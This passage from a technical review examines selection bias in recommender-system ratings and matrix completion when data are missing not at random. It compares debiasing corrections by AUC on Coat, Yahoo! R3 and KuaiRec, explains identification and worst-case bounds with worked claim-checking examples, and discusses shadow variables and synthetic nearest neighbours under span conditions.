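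Ding and colleagues take a more cautious approach that limits the damage hidden causes can do. The analyst picks a number Γ and assumes that the true weight 1/*p* lies between 1 + (1/*p̂* − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/*p̂* − 1)Γ. With *p̂* = 0.05 and Γ = 2, the weight could be anything from 10.5 to 39. Training then minimises the error under the worst weights in that range. This does not guarantee an unbiased result, and it relies on the analyst's choice of Γ. *PUID* replaces the single range with personalised ones.

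### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers convert star ratings into likes and dislikes and report the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Two large comparisons use the same random ratings in Coat and Yahoo! R3, and both count three stars or more as a like. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* adds 21 existing corrections to a small neural network that combines user and item factors. It also uses KuaiRec, which has about 4.68 million watch ratios for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, covering over 99 per cent of user-video pairs. Zheng and colleagues add 21 corrections to plain matrix factorisation. The table shows the AUC for the two base models side by side.

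| Correction | Coat, neural | Coat, factorisation | Yahoo! R3, neural | Yahoo! R3, factorisation | KuaiRec, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.703 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.835 |
| IPS | 0.758 | 0.717 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.836 |
| Doubly robust joint training | 0.768 | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.685 | 0.837 |
| MRDR | 0.768 | 0.727 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.835 |
| Best existing correction | 0.770 | 0.745 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.842 |
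| The paper's own method | 0.775 | 0.749 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.854 |

For the neural model, the last row shows the likelihood method alone. Adding a doubly robust term raised its AUC on Yahoo! R3 to just over 0.71.

The case for correction is strongest on Yahoo! R3, where doubly robust joint training improved both base models by more than 0.01, several times the variation between runs. With factorisation, all 21 corrections beat the uncorrected model on both data sets. Researchers promoting other methods report similar results. *BPL* (2025) tested many methods on the same random ratings and reports that StableDR and a related method were consistently strong among its baseline corrections.

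With the neural model, the gains on the other two data sets are tiny. On Coat, joint training raised AUC by 0.006, less than the variation of about 0.011 between runs, and IPS did slightly worse than no correction. On KuaiRec, joint training added 0.002. MRDR, which should help when propensities are small, never differed from ordinary joint training by more than 0.004.

On Coat, the choice of base model mattered more than the correction. The neural model with no correction scored 0.762, higher than factorisation with any of the corrections, including the new one. On Yahoo! R3, however, the best corrected factorisation scored 0.035 higher than the uncorrected neural model. The two papers' results also differ on individual methods. On Coat, the variant that balances recorded features did better than joint training when the base model was factorisation (0.734 against 0.723) but worse when it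 was the neural model (0.761 against 0.768).

Scores from other papers are hard to add to this table. *A Novel Generative Model with Causality Constraint for Mitigating Biases in Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, counts only ratings of four stars or more as likes, and its version of the Yahoo! R3 data contains 129,179 self-selected ratings, compared with 311,704 in Zheng and colleagues' version.

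### Tuning and the use of random ratings

A method can also score best because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, showed this with seven recent deep learning models for recommendation. Any of the seven could score best when the competing models were left untuned. The same thing could happen in comparisons of corrections for selection bias, although their experiment did not study those.

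The neural comparison lists a single range of learning rates, model sizes and other settings, which was apparently searched for every method. Its own method has two further settings, and the one that balances the likelihood against the other loss substantially affected the results. Zheng and colleagues use the search range of an earlier paper and say they "follow the results" in it, which may mean that they copied the scores of existing methods. They tuned the penalties for their own method with an automatic search. We can't assume that the new and existing methods were treated equally in either paper.

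Random ratings can give a method a further advantage. The neural comparison does not use them to estimate propensities, but neither it nor Zheng and colleagues report which ratings were used to choose the settings. If the settings were chosen by results on the random test ratings, every score is somewhat too high, and methods with more settings gain the most. *ConAlign* (2026), which gives all its methods the same factorisation model, uses "Bayesian estimation" for the IPS propensities. If that means naive Bayes, the propensities require a random sample of ratings that the uncorrected model does not use.

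Some evidence suggests that the benefit remains after tuning. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) ran a grid search for every baseline and chose the settings on validation data, and uncorrected factorisation still came last in its general test. But some of the competing methods learned from random ratings, so the methods did not all have the same training data.

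Results on Coat also suggest that tuning an uncorrected method can remove much of the gain. In Wang and colleagues' table, uncorrected probabilistic matrix factorisation has a squared error of 1.239 on the random coats, compared with 0.990 for doubly robust joint training. Ma and Chen ran a method of the same name on Coat, also without weights, and got 1.000, within about 1 per cent of the doubly robust result. The two papers may differ in more than tuning.

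The large gain on Yahoo! R3 is harder to explain by tuning, because doubly robust training halved the squared error of unweighted factorisation. As with the 2016 IPS result, though, part of the gain probably comes from lowering all predictions rather than from learning which users like which songs. Lowering every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, which joint training raised only from 0.682 to 0.696 for one base model and from 0.673 to 0.685 for the other. The correction on Yahoo! R3 is well worth having for a service that needs accurate predicted ratings, but it has brought only a small improvement for one that just needs to put songs in the right order.

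## When do the observed data fail to determine the missing values?

Every correction described so far uses something besides the observed ratings, such as a random sample, recorded details about the viewers or a model of how they choose. The analyst needs these additions because two very different tables can produce the same observed data.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose people have checked 40 per cent of a large collection of claims. In one scenario, 90 per cent of the claims are true, and each claim has a 0.4 chance of being checked, whether it is true or false. In another, only half the claims are true. A true claim has a 0.72 chance of being checked and a false one has a 0.08 chance, perhaps because evidence for true claims is easier to find.

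| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and true | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | 0.5 × 0.72 = 36% |
| Checked and false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% | 0.5 × 0.08 = 4% |
| Unchecked | 60% | 60% |
| True share of the unchecked claims | 90% | 23% |

If the claims are independent of each other, the first three rows fix the probability of every possible set of records. Each set therefore has the same probability in both worlds, and checking a million more claims in the same way would not help distinguish them. The share of true claims is not identified, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions do not determine a single value for it. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states the general rule that, without any assumptions, the observed data cannot identify the quantities of interest in an MNAR model.

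In the first world, entries are missing completely at random (MCAR), while in the second, the chance that an entry is observed depends on its realised value. Both worlds satisfy positivity, so positivity alone is not enough to determine the missing values.

### Worst-case bounds

The data still rule out some answers. Let *q* be the share of true claims among the unchecked ones. The overall share of true claims is then

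0.36 + 0.60 × *q*.

The records contain no information about *q*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The share of all claims that are true can be anywhere from 36 per cent, if every unchecked claim is false, to 96 per cent, if every unchecked claim is true.

Let θ be the share of claims that are true. Every θ from 0.36 to 0.96 fits the data, so no narrower interval is justified. Observing true claims with probability 0.36/θ and false ones with probability 0.04/(1 − θ) would reproduce the records exactly, and both are valid probabilities throughout this range.

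*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1989) showed that a limit on the range of an outcome implies a simple bound on its average, and described this kind of restriction as new. According to the 2023 textbook, William Cochran had already used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide.

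*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) bounds the average of a whole table of ratings from 1 to *M* by giving every missing rating the lowest value and then the highest. The width of the interval is (*M* − 1) times the missing share. Suppose viewers have given 5 per cent of all possible ratings on a five-star scale, with an average of 4. The average of the whole table then lies between 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 and 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.95, which is almost the entire scale. Given only the observed ratings, the average of the missing ones could be anywhere from 1 to 5.

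### Sensitivity analysis

At the lower bound, people have checked every true claim, and at the upper bound, they have checked every false one. An analyst who finds these extremes implausible can assume a limit on how selective the checking was and see how the answer changes.

Let true claims be *k* times as likely as false ones to get a check. The checked claims contain nine true ones for every false one. This ratio is *k* times the ratio of true to false claims in the whole collection, so

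θ/(1 − θ) = 9/*k*, which gives θ = 9/(9 + *k*).

| *k* | True share of all claims | Propensity, true claims | Propensity, false claims | True share of unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 96% | 0.375 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 65% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 23% |
| 16 | 36% | 1 | 0.0625 | 0% |

An analyst who can justify a *k* between 1 and 3 can report that 75 to 90 per cent of the claims are true. The justification has to come from outside the records, because every row of the table fits them equally well. On LaunchCast, the random ratings implied that a five was about 16 times as likely to be observed as a one, so a *k* of 9 would not be unusual for ratings, but this isn't evidence about how people check claims.

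Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers faced the same problem with infections, because only a small, unrepresentative part of the population had taken a test. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows the worst-case bounds by limiting how selective the testing was and how many infections the tests missed. The resulting bounds on the fatality rate excluded rates as low as flu's, which some people were then suggesting. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) also derives bounds, but concludes that random testing would be a better way to narrow them than stronger assumptions.

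### Why the data cannot test for MAR

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) argues that there is no general test of whether data are MAR, because for every MNAR model there is a MAR model that fits the observed data equally well.

A fitted MNAR model has three parts: the probability of each pattern of missing entries, the distribution of the observed values within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the observed values and the pattern. The data constrain only the first two. The third comes entirely from the model's assumptions, so the analyst can replace it without changing the fit. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with the model's distribution of the missing values given only the observed values, not the pattern.

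*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) adds that this replacement always preserves the fit, but the result is MAR only under a further condition. The second world does not meet this condition. Since 50 per cent of all claims there are true, the replacement makes half of the unchecked claims true, and the overall true share becomes 0.36 + 0.30 = 66 per cent. The propensity is then 0.36/0.66 = 0.55 for true claims and 0.04/0.34 = 0.12 for false ones, so the result is still MNAR.

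The first world is still a MAR model with the same fit. For tables of counts, Molenberghs and colleagues also give a procedure that fits the most flexible MAR model to the observed proportions. Here it produces the first world, in which 90 per cent of the unchecked claims are true. Morikawa and colleagues credit the general result to James Robins and Richard Gill, who showed in 1997 that for data with finitely many possible values, such as star ratings, any distribution of observed data has a MAR model that reproduces it. That model may imply a different complete table from the one the analyst started with.

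A test of MAR therefore compares one MAR model with one MNAR model. If the MNAR model fits better, the analyst can reject that MAR model, but another MAR model fits as well as the MNAR model.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a Slovenian opinion survey taken a month before the December 1990 vote on independence. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know". In the worst cases, the yes vote would be 69.4 per cent if every uncertain answer counted against independence and 90.4 per cent if every one counted in favour. A MAR model gave an estimate of 89.2 per cent, and a published MNAR model gave 78.2 per cent. Likelihood tests rejected the simpler models in one family, including the MCAR one, and left four MNAR models that fitted the observed counts perfectly but filled in the missing answers very differently. All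 four have the same MAR counterpart, which gives 89.2 per cent.

The actual result of the vote was 88.5 per cent. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. The result is good evidence about this survey, but the survey answers could not have supplied it. It is also weak evidence about film ratings, which people have other reasons for leaving out.

Data can contradict some narrower models. With two yes-or-no questions, either of which people may leave unanswered, there are nine possible records: four with both answers, four with one answer and one with none. Their probabilities add up to one, so the data determine eight free numbers. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes MAR and MNAR models with seven parameters, too few to fit every possible set of eight numbers. If such a model doesn't fit the data, it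 is refuted, but a good fit does not exclude other models that fit equally well.

### Correct averages and wrong entries

An example by Morikawa and colleagues shows that an analyst can estimate every average correctly and still be wrong about the missing entries. In a film version of the example, each viewer has a 1/2 chance of liking each of three films, independently of the other two. A third of viewers rate all three. A viewer who would like the third film has a 1/2 chance of rating only the first two and a 1/6 chance of rating only the first. These two chances swap for a viewer who would dislike the third film.

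The observed ratings have the same distribution as they would if each viewer had been assigned one of the three patterns at random, with equal probability. An analyst who assumes this will correctly conclude that half of all viewers would like the third film, but will predict the same 50 per cent for everyone who has not rated it. In fact, 75 per cent of those who rated two films would like it, compared with 25 per cent of those who rated only one. The assumption is therefore harmless for estimating the average but not for choosing which viewers to recommend the film to.

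### What low rank adds

The two-world proof uses only three totals. A table also shows where the checked claims are, and if the table has low rank, those positions can distinguish worlds with the same totals.

Let the rows be reference works and the columns questions, as before. Suppose every work answers half the questions correctly because they are easy, and gets the other half wrong because they are hard. Each answer to an easy question has a 0.72 chance of being checked, and each answer to a hard one has a 0.08 chance. The totals are again 36 per cent checked and true, 4 per cent checked and false, and 60 per cent unchecked. But the easy columns are now about 72 per cent full and contain only ones, while the hard columns are about 8 per cent full and contain only zeros. If instead every answer had a 0.9 chance of being right and a 0.4 chance of being checked, all columns would be about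 40 per cent full and contain mostly ones. The analyst can therefore distinguish the two cases and fill the gaps in each column with that column's average.

The checkers in this example select on the signal, because the questions' difficulty determines both the answers and the checks. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's consistency theorem covers far more general tables. The error of their ratio estimator goes to zero as the table grows, given low rank, positivity, propensities that depend smoothly on the expected value, and noise and observations that are independent from entry to entry.

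Bhattacharya and Chatterjee point out that this also establishes identification, at least approximately. Suppose two low-rank tables produced the same distribution of observed data. The estimator uses only the observed data, so in a large table its result would be close to both, and the two tables would have to be close to each other. The average squared difference between them is at most twice the sum of the estimator's average squared errors for each. The result concerns averages over very large tables, so the two could still differ greatly in a few rows. This argument requires positivity, although other methods can recover some entries without it.

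### Selection on the noise

The theorem does not cover selection on the realised value, and a small change to the set-up shows why. Suppose every viewer's expected rating for every film is 3, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Viewers rate a film only when the noise is positive. About half the table is then visible, and every visible rating is 4.

A table of 4s has rank one and fits the observed ratings perfectly, including any held out for testing. The mask looks like a series of coin tosses, so any method that estimates propensities from it gives every entry the same weight, and the weighted average is still 4. The ratio estimator also approaches 4 as the table grows. But the expected rating is 3 and the missing ratings are all 2s, so more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

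The same observations could arise if every rating were a 4, without any noise, and viewers posted half of them at random. The complete table of expected ratings is all 3s in the first case and all 4s in the second. Both tables have rank one, so low rank gives the analyst no reason to prefer either.

The observed data can fail to determine the missing values even when positivity holds, meaning that every value has some chance of being observed, unlike the rating of 2. Take the original two worlds. In the first, every answer has a 0.9 chance of being right and a 0.4 chance of being checked. In the second, suppose every answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and right answers are checked with probability 0.72 and wrong ones with probability 0.08. In both worlds, each cell independently shows a one with probability 0.36, a zero with probability 0.04 and a blank with probability 0.60. These probabilities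 are the same in every row and column, so a cell's position, which helped with the easy and hard questions, carries no information here. Yet the expected value of every cell is 0.9 in the first world and 0.5 in the second.

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee exclude this case by making an entry's chance of being observed a function of its expected value rather than its realised value. In one of their simulations, each entry is a random 1 or 0, and an entry with an expected value of 0.8 has a 0.8 chance of being observed whether it turns out to be 1 or 0. They call their setting self-masking, a term for a variable whose own value affects whether it is missing. Selection on the expected value is the same as selection on the realised value only when there is no noise.

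Other theory for MNAR matrices has a similar restriction. Ma and Chen's propensities and those in the joint low-rank model do not depend on the noise. Agarwal and colleagues drop both positivity and independent observation, but still require the noise to have mean zero given the mask. Much of the matrix theory labelled MNAR thus assumes that people do not choose whether to report a value based on how it turned out. Its guarantees apply to viewers who choose films by genre, but not to those who post a rating only when a film surprises them.

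Methods that allow selection on the noise need other information. Naive Bayes needs a random sample of ratings, and the likelihood method with correlated noise needs the shape of the noise distribution. If the analyst in the example knew that the noise was always +1 or −1 with equal probability, the visible 4s could come only from an expected rating of 3 or 5. An expected rating of 5 would sometimes produce a 6, which the scale does not allow, so the expected rating would have to be 3. Without that knowledge of the noise, the visible 4s fit a table without noise just as well.

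### Shadow variables

A shadow variable can also identify the missing values. It is recorded for every entry, observed or missing, and is related to the entry's value. Given that value, it is independent of whether the entry is observed. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a variable to identify the complete distribution.

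In *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024), the missing value is how much a person drinks, which some survey participants do not report, and the shadow variable is whether the person has alcoholic hepatitis. The two are related because long-term drinking is a main cause of the disease. Laboratory results show whether each participant has the disease, and the paper argues that having it should not directly affect whether people report their drinking.

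Here is how this could work for the claims. Suppose the analyst knows for every claim, checked or not, whether a second encyclopaedia agrees with it. Among the checked claims, it agrees with 80 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. If agreement makes no difference to the chance of a check once the truth of the claim is fixed, the same two rates hold among the unchecked claims. Suppose the encyclopaedia agrees with 41.7 per cent of those. The true share *q* of the unchecked claims then satisfies

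0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.417,

so *q* is 0.233, and the overall share is 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.233 = 50 per cent. This is the second world. In the first, the encyclopaedia would have agreed with 75 per cent of the unchecked claims.

Chen and colleagues write the general version as one equation for each value *f* of the shadow variable:

Σ α(*f*, *y*) × (1/π(*y*) − 1) = β(*f*).

The sum runs over the possible values *y* of an entry. The analyst can estimate α(*f*, *y*), the share of all entries that are observed with shadow value *f* and value *y*, and β(*f*), the share that are missing with shadow value *f*. The unknown propensity π(*y*) is the probability that an entry with value *y* is observed, so for each observed entry with that value there are, on average, 1/π(*y*) − 1 missing ones.

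The equations have a unique solution only if the shadow variable distinguishes the possible values well enough, a condition called completeness. For finitely many values, completeness requires the columns of α to be linearly independent. A yes-or-no shadow variable provides two equations, which is enough when a claim is either true or false but not when a rating can be one to five stars. If completeness fails, the equations can still narrow the worst-case bounds. Chen and colleagues tested this in a partly simulated experiment on real customer-service dialogues, which they scored with language models. Using these scores narrowed the bounds by about 89 per cent.

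### Why a shadow variable is hard to defend

The exclusion restriction, which requires that the variable have no further connection with whether an entry is observed, is hard to justify because the observed data cannot test it directly. Chen and colleagues also warn that making the variable more informative about the value can weaken exclusion. A second encyclopaedia may be more likely to agree with famous claims, which may also be easier to check. MovieLens members' expectations predicted their later ratings well, but members probably also used those expectations to decide what to watch.

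Small violations can matter. If the encyclopaedia's agreement rates were ten percentage points lower among unchecked claims than among checked ones, 62 per cent of all claims would be true instead of 50. The estimate is more sensitive when the shadow variable is only weakly related to the value. An error of one percentage point in both agreement rates shifts the estimated true share by 1.2 points when the rates are 80 and 30 per cent, but by 6 points when they are 60 and 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting how much the odds of a missing value may vary with the shadow variable, and reporting how the bounds widen as that limit is relaxed.

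Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a 2013 analysis he had co-authored of credit applications to a German bank. The bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The 2013 analysis used the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address as the shadow variable, because it had almost no effect on acceptance. But it also had almost no relation to default, with a test statistic of 0.33, far below the threshold of 10 that Bücker uses for a relevant variable.

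None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable either, because the only one above the threshold, the credit bureau score, was also related to acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an online lender, where his test rejected exclusion for all six characteristics. The test is not conclusive, because in his simulations a valid shadow variable also appeared to violate exclusion. This happens because such a variable is related to the outcome, which affects who is selected.

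His more general argument does not depend on the test. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any recorded characteristic that predicts them, so a characteristic informative enough to serve as a shadow variable will usually have influenced the lending decision. The same argument seems to apply to a recommender that chooses what viewers see using everything it has recorded about them.

Even a variable that satisfies exclusion may provide little information about how strongly observation depends on the outcome. In Bücker's simulations with 8,000 units, the 95 per cent confidence set for the strength of this dependence was bounded in 88.5 per cent of samples when the shadow variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the unpredictable part of the outcome, but in only 6.8 per cent when the correlation was 0.05. With the weaker variable, the data therefore usually set no limit on the strength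 in at least one direction.

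## Can an entry be recovered if it could never have been observed?

Methods that use shadow variables still require positivity. Their equations contain 1/π(*y*), which is undefined if people never report an entry of value *y*. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) also requires positivity, because it leaves out every entry with a propensity of zero. Clipping the propensities at a floor doesn't bring those entries back, because IPS weights only observed entries.

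A single such entry also makes the usual error bounds infinite, even if every other entry is easy to estimate. Low rank can avoid both problems because it lets an analyst calculate an entry from other entries, whatever its own propensity.

### The missing corner of a small table

Here are two viewers' scores out of ten:

| | Drama | Horror film |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 2 | 4 |
| Eve | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank one, the horror film's score is twice the drama's in every row, so Eve's missing score is 6. In general, the missing corner is *bc*/*a*, where *a* is the opposite corner and *b* and *c* are the other two. The formula doesn't contain the probability that Eve watches the horror film, so it works even if that probability is zero.

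The formula requires *a* to be nonzero. If Dan had given both films a 0, his row would give no information about how the two films compare, and the table would have rank one whatever Eve's missing score was. A small *a* can also cause large errors when the scores contain noise. If Dan's expected score for the drama is 2 but he gives it a 1, the formula puts Eve's score at 12, which is off the scale. A practical method therefore has to combine many rows and columns.

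### Synthetic nearest neighbours

Agarwal and colleagues do this with a method called synthetic nearest neighbours (SNN). It estimates one missing entry at a time, using anchor rows and columns. The anchor rows have an observed entry in the target's column, the anchor columns have one in the target's row, and together they form a block with no gaps. For a missing film rating, the anchor rows are viewers who rated the target film, the anchor columns are films that the target viewer rated, and every anchor viewer has rated every anchor film. The method has four steps:

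1. Find a set of anchor rows and columns.
2. Reduce the noise in the block by splitting it into rank-one pieces and keeping only the largest few.
3. Give each anchor row a weight, so that the weighted sum of the rows matches the target row as closely as possible on the anchor columns. If several sets of weights fit equally well, use the set with the smallest sum of squares.
4. Apply the same weights to the anchor rows' entries in the target column, and limit the result to the rating scale.

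In the small table, Dan is the only anchor row and the drama is the only anchor column. Eve's 3 for the drama is 1.5 times Dan's 2, so Dan's weight is 1.5. Dan's entry in the target column is 4, so the prediction for Eve is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

Ordinary nearest-neighbour methods average rows that are close to the target row. Such rows may not exist, even in a rank-one table like that of Ana, Ben and Cleo, where each row is a multiple of the others but can be far from them in value. SNN needs only a weighted combination of rows that matches the target, and the weights can be negative.

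Finding the anchors can be the hard part. The 2026 version of the method first sorts the mask into dense groups of rows and columns. If that doesn't produce a good enough block, it searches for full blocks that would stop being full if any other row or column were added. Finding one such block is easy, but finding the largest is much harder.

A sparse random mask may contain no useful block. A rank-five table generally needs at least five anchor rows and five anchor columns. With five of each, the 25 entries where they cross must all be observed, along with five entries in the target's row and five in its column. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table with independent observations and a propensity of 0.05 everywhere, the expected number of fully observed sets of these 35 entries is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for a given target. The expected number reaches one only when the propensity is about 0.18. SNN therefore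 relies on clustering in the mask, such as critics who rate nearly everything, or a short list of famous films that a service asks every new member to rate.

### Easy and hard claims

A block without gaps is not enough to recover the entry, even if the anchor rows fit the target row perfectly. Suppose the rows are sources, the columns are claims, and each cell holds the source's chance of being right about that claim, without noise. Each source has two latent factors, its score on easy claims and its score on hard ones. Source A has factors (1, 0.9) and source B has (1, 0.1). An easy claim has factors (1, 0) and a hard claim has (0, 1).

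People have checked A and B on everything, but they have checked the target source only on easy claims, where it scores 1.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Source B | 1 | 0.1 |
| Target | 1 | ? |

The anchor rows are A and B, and the anchor columns are the easy claims. Any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the target's scores exactly. SNN picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.5 and 0.5, and predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the hard claims. The prediction is the same whether the true score is 0.9, where all the weight should be on A, or 0.1, where it should all be on B. Checking another thousand easy claims would not change it.

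Now suppose someone checks the target on one mixed claim with the factors (0.5, 0.5). A scores 0.95 on it, B scores 0.55 and the target scores 0.95. The weights must now satisfy two equations:

*w*A + *w*B = 1

0.95*w*A + 0.55*w*B = 0.95.

The only solution is a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the target's score on hard claims is 0.9. If the target had scored 0.55 on the mixed claim, that score would have been 0.1. In both cases, nobody has checked the target on a hard claim, and its propensity for hard claims can be zero.

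### The span conditions

Two of the conditions in Agarwal and colleagues' theory explain the difference. The row-span condition requires the target row's latent factors to be a weighted combination of the anchor rows' factors. The example meets this condition from the start because, whatever the target's hard score *h* is, some combination of (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.1) equals (1, *h*), so correct weights exist.

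The column-span condition requires the target column's factors to be a weighted combination of the anchor columns' factors. It fails when all the anchor columns are easy claims, because no multiple of (1, 0) equals (0, 1). Many weights then fit the easy claims perfectly, and those claims can't determine which weights are correct. Adding the mixed claim makes the condition hold, since (0, 1) = 2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0). The same combination gives the answer, 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9.

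Agarwal and colleagues suggest judging the row-span condition by how well the anchor rows fit the target row. In the example, this fit is perfect with or without the mixed claim, so it can't be used to detect that the column-span condition fails. The failure is visible in the target column. A and B score identically on every easy claim but very differently on the hard ones, so no combination of easy columns can reproduce the hard column. The 2021 version cites earlier work by the same group that includes a statistical test for this kind of failure.

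Both checks can pass even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the target is an encyclopaedia last revised ten years ago, A and B are up to date, and the hard claims concern recent events. If the anchor claims all concern older events, the target may match A on all of them, including the mixed claim. SNN then predicts 0.9, although the true score may be 0.4. The row-span condition fails because no combination of A and B includes the factor that makes the target out of date. To detect the problem, the analyst needs an outdated work among the anchor rows and some claims about recent events among those people have checked in the target.

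A condition can also hold so weakly that a small error in a score causes a large error in the estimate. If the extra claim had the factors (0.95, 0.05), the target would score 0.995 on it when *h* is 0.9 and 0.955 when *h* is 0.1. An error of 0.01 in that score would change the estimate of *h* by 0.2.

The denoising step can lose the same information. With 100 easy claims and the original mixed claim, the anchor block's two singular values are about 14.2 and 0.28. An analyst who keeps only the larger piece discards most of what distinguishes A from B, and the prediction returns to 0.50. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the block's nonzero singular values are similar in size and that the analyst keeps the correct number of pieces.

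The remaining condition, that the noise averages zero given the latent factors and the mask, cannot be tested. If checkers recorded only the target's correct answers to mixed claims, its mixed score would be 1, and so would its predicted hard score.

### How many observations does this take?

Under these conditions and some standard ones on the noise, the 2026 paper bounds the error for a single entry. With *N* anchor rows, *N* anchor columns and a block of rank *r*, the bound is of order

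*r*/√*N* + √*r*/*N*^(1/4),

leaving out a slowly growing logarithm. The second term shrinks more slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many anchor rows and 16 times as many anchor columns.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate how many observations they need to estimate every entry of an *n* by *n* table when all the entries share the same anchors. For an error of order δ, they need about *r*²/δ² anchor rows and *r*²/δ⁴ anchor columns, or roughly *nr*²/δ⁴ observations in total. Existing methods need about *nr*/δ² observations when an analyst can sample entries at random. Doing without random sampling therefore increases the number of observations by a factor of order *r*/δ².

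For a rank of 5 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the factor is 500. The formula for anchor columns gives 250,000, which is more columns than most tables have. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the data requirement grows, not how much data a particular table needs. Agarwal and colleagues also expect that a sharper proof could improve the bound. The comparison is also slightly unfair to SNN, because the random-sampling figure limits only the average error, while the SNN figure applies to every entry.

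The method can also give a confidence interval for each estimate. The interval accounts for noise in the target's row, its column and the anchor block, but not for a failure of the span conditions. The example with only easy claims has no noise, so the interval would shrink to the single value 0.5, even though the true value is 0.9 or 0.1.

In simulations with tables from 25 by 25 to 500 by 500, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time. But the target was the only missing entry, the span conditions held by construction, and the method was given the correct rank.

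### Simulations under three masks

Agarwal and colleagues compared SNN with two corrections for selection, using a simulated table of 100 viewers and 100 films. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, had rank five and contained no noise. About 35 per cent of them were visible under each of three masks:

- **Random:** every rating had the same propensity, 0.35.
- **Opinionated viewers:** ratings far from 3 were more likely to be visible, but every propensity was at least 0.01 and the observations were independent. There were 25 very active viewers and 25 widely seen films. About 98 per cent of the ratings were visible where these two groups met, and only 2 per cent where neither was involved.
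- **Favourite genres:** each viewer had a 93 per cent chance of rating each of 21 core films. Outside the core, viewers rated every film in their favourite genre and no others.

The experiments compared SNN with Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's ratio method and with Soft-Impute with weights estimated from the mask, as in Ma and Chen. Under the random mask, SNN and Soft-Impute had much lower errors than the ratio method. Under the mask with opinionated viewers, SNN stayed accurate, while the other two methods had considerably larger errors. Under the genre mask, which violates positivity and independence, SNN still had the lowest average error, but its results varied more across trials.

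The genre mask may explain the variation. To predict a romance fan's rating of a horror film, SNN can use only the roughly 20 horror fans as anchor rows and only core films as anchor columns. Horror fans have similar latent factors, so reproducing a romance fan's ratings from theirs may take large positive and negative weights. These weights do no harm when the ratings contain no noise, but they would magnify any noise in real ratings.

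The design also favours SNN because both MNAR masks contain a dense core that provides anchors. The results show that weighting can fail where local reconstruction works, but they don't show how often real masks have this form. In the 2021 experiments, correcting the rival methods for selection made little difference to their performance. The original version of the spectral method behind the ratio estimator did better than the corrected one under all three masks.

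### Blocks that nobody has observed

Sometimes a whole region of the table is out of reach. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study predictions for new combinations of familiar things, such as a robot handling an object whose mass and shape it has met separately but never together. In its simplest form, the problem is a table cut into four blocks:

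| | First columns | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| First rows | *M*₁₁, observed | *M*₁₂, observed |
| Other rows | *M*₂₁, observed | *M*₂₂, never observed |

Without noise, if *M*₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table, the unseen block is *M*₂₁*M*₁₁⁺*M*₁₂, the matrix form of *bc*/*a*. Here *M*₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *M*₁₁, which exists even when *M*₁₁ has no ordinary inverse. The rank condition means that every latent factor that matters in the unseen block also shows up in the corner block. The example with only easy claims doesn't meet this condition, because the corner block, which holds A's and B's scores on easy claims, has rank one, while the whole table has rank two. Simchowitz and colleagues give a similar example of a table with no unique completion.

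Real tables are rarely exactly low-rank. Their singular values usually decline gradually, while most theory for MNAR tables assumes a sharp drop. Keeping too few factors leaves out part of the pattern. But with *r* factors, the error bound multiplies the squared error on the corner block by *r*⁴, so each extra factor makes the bound more sensitive to errors there.

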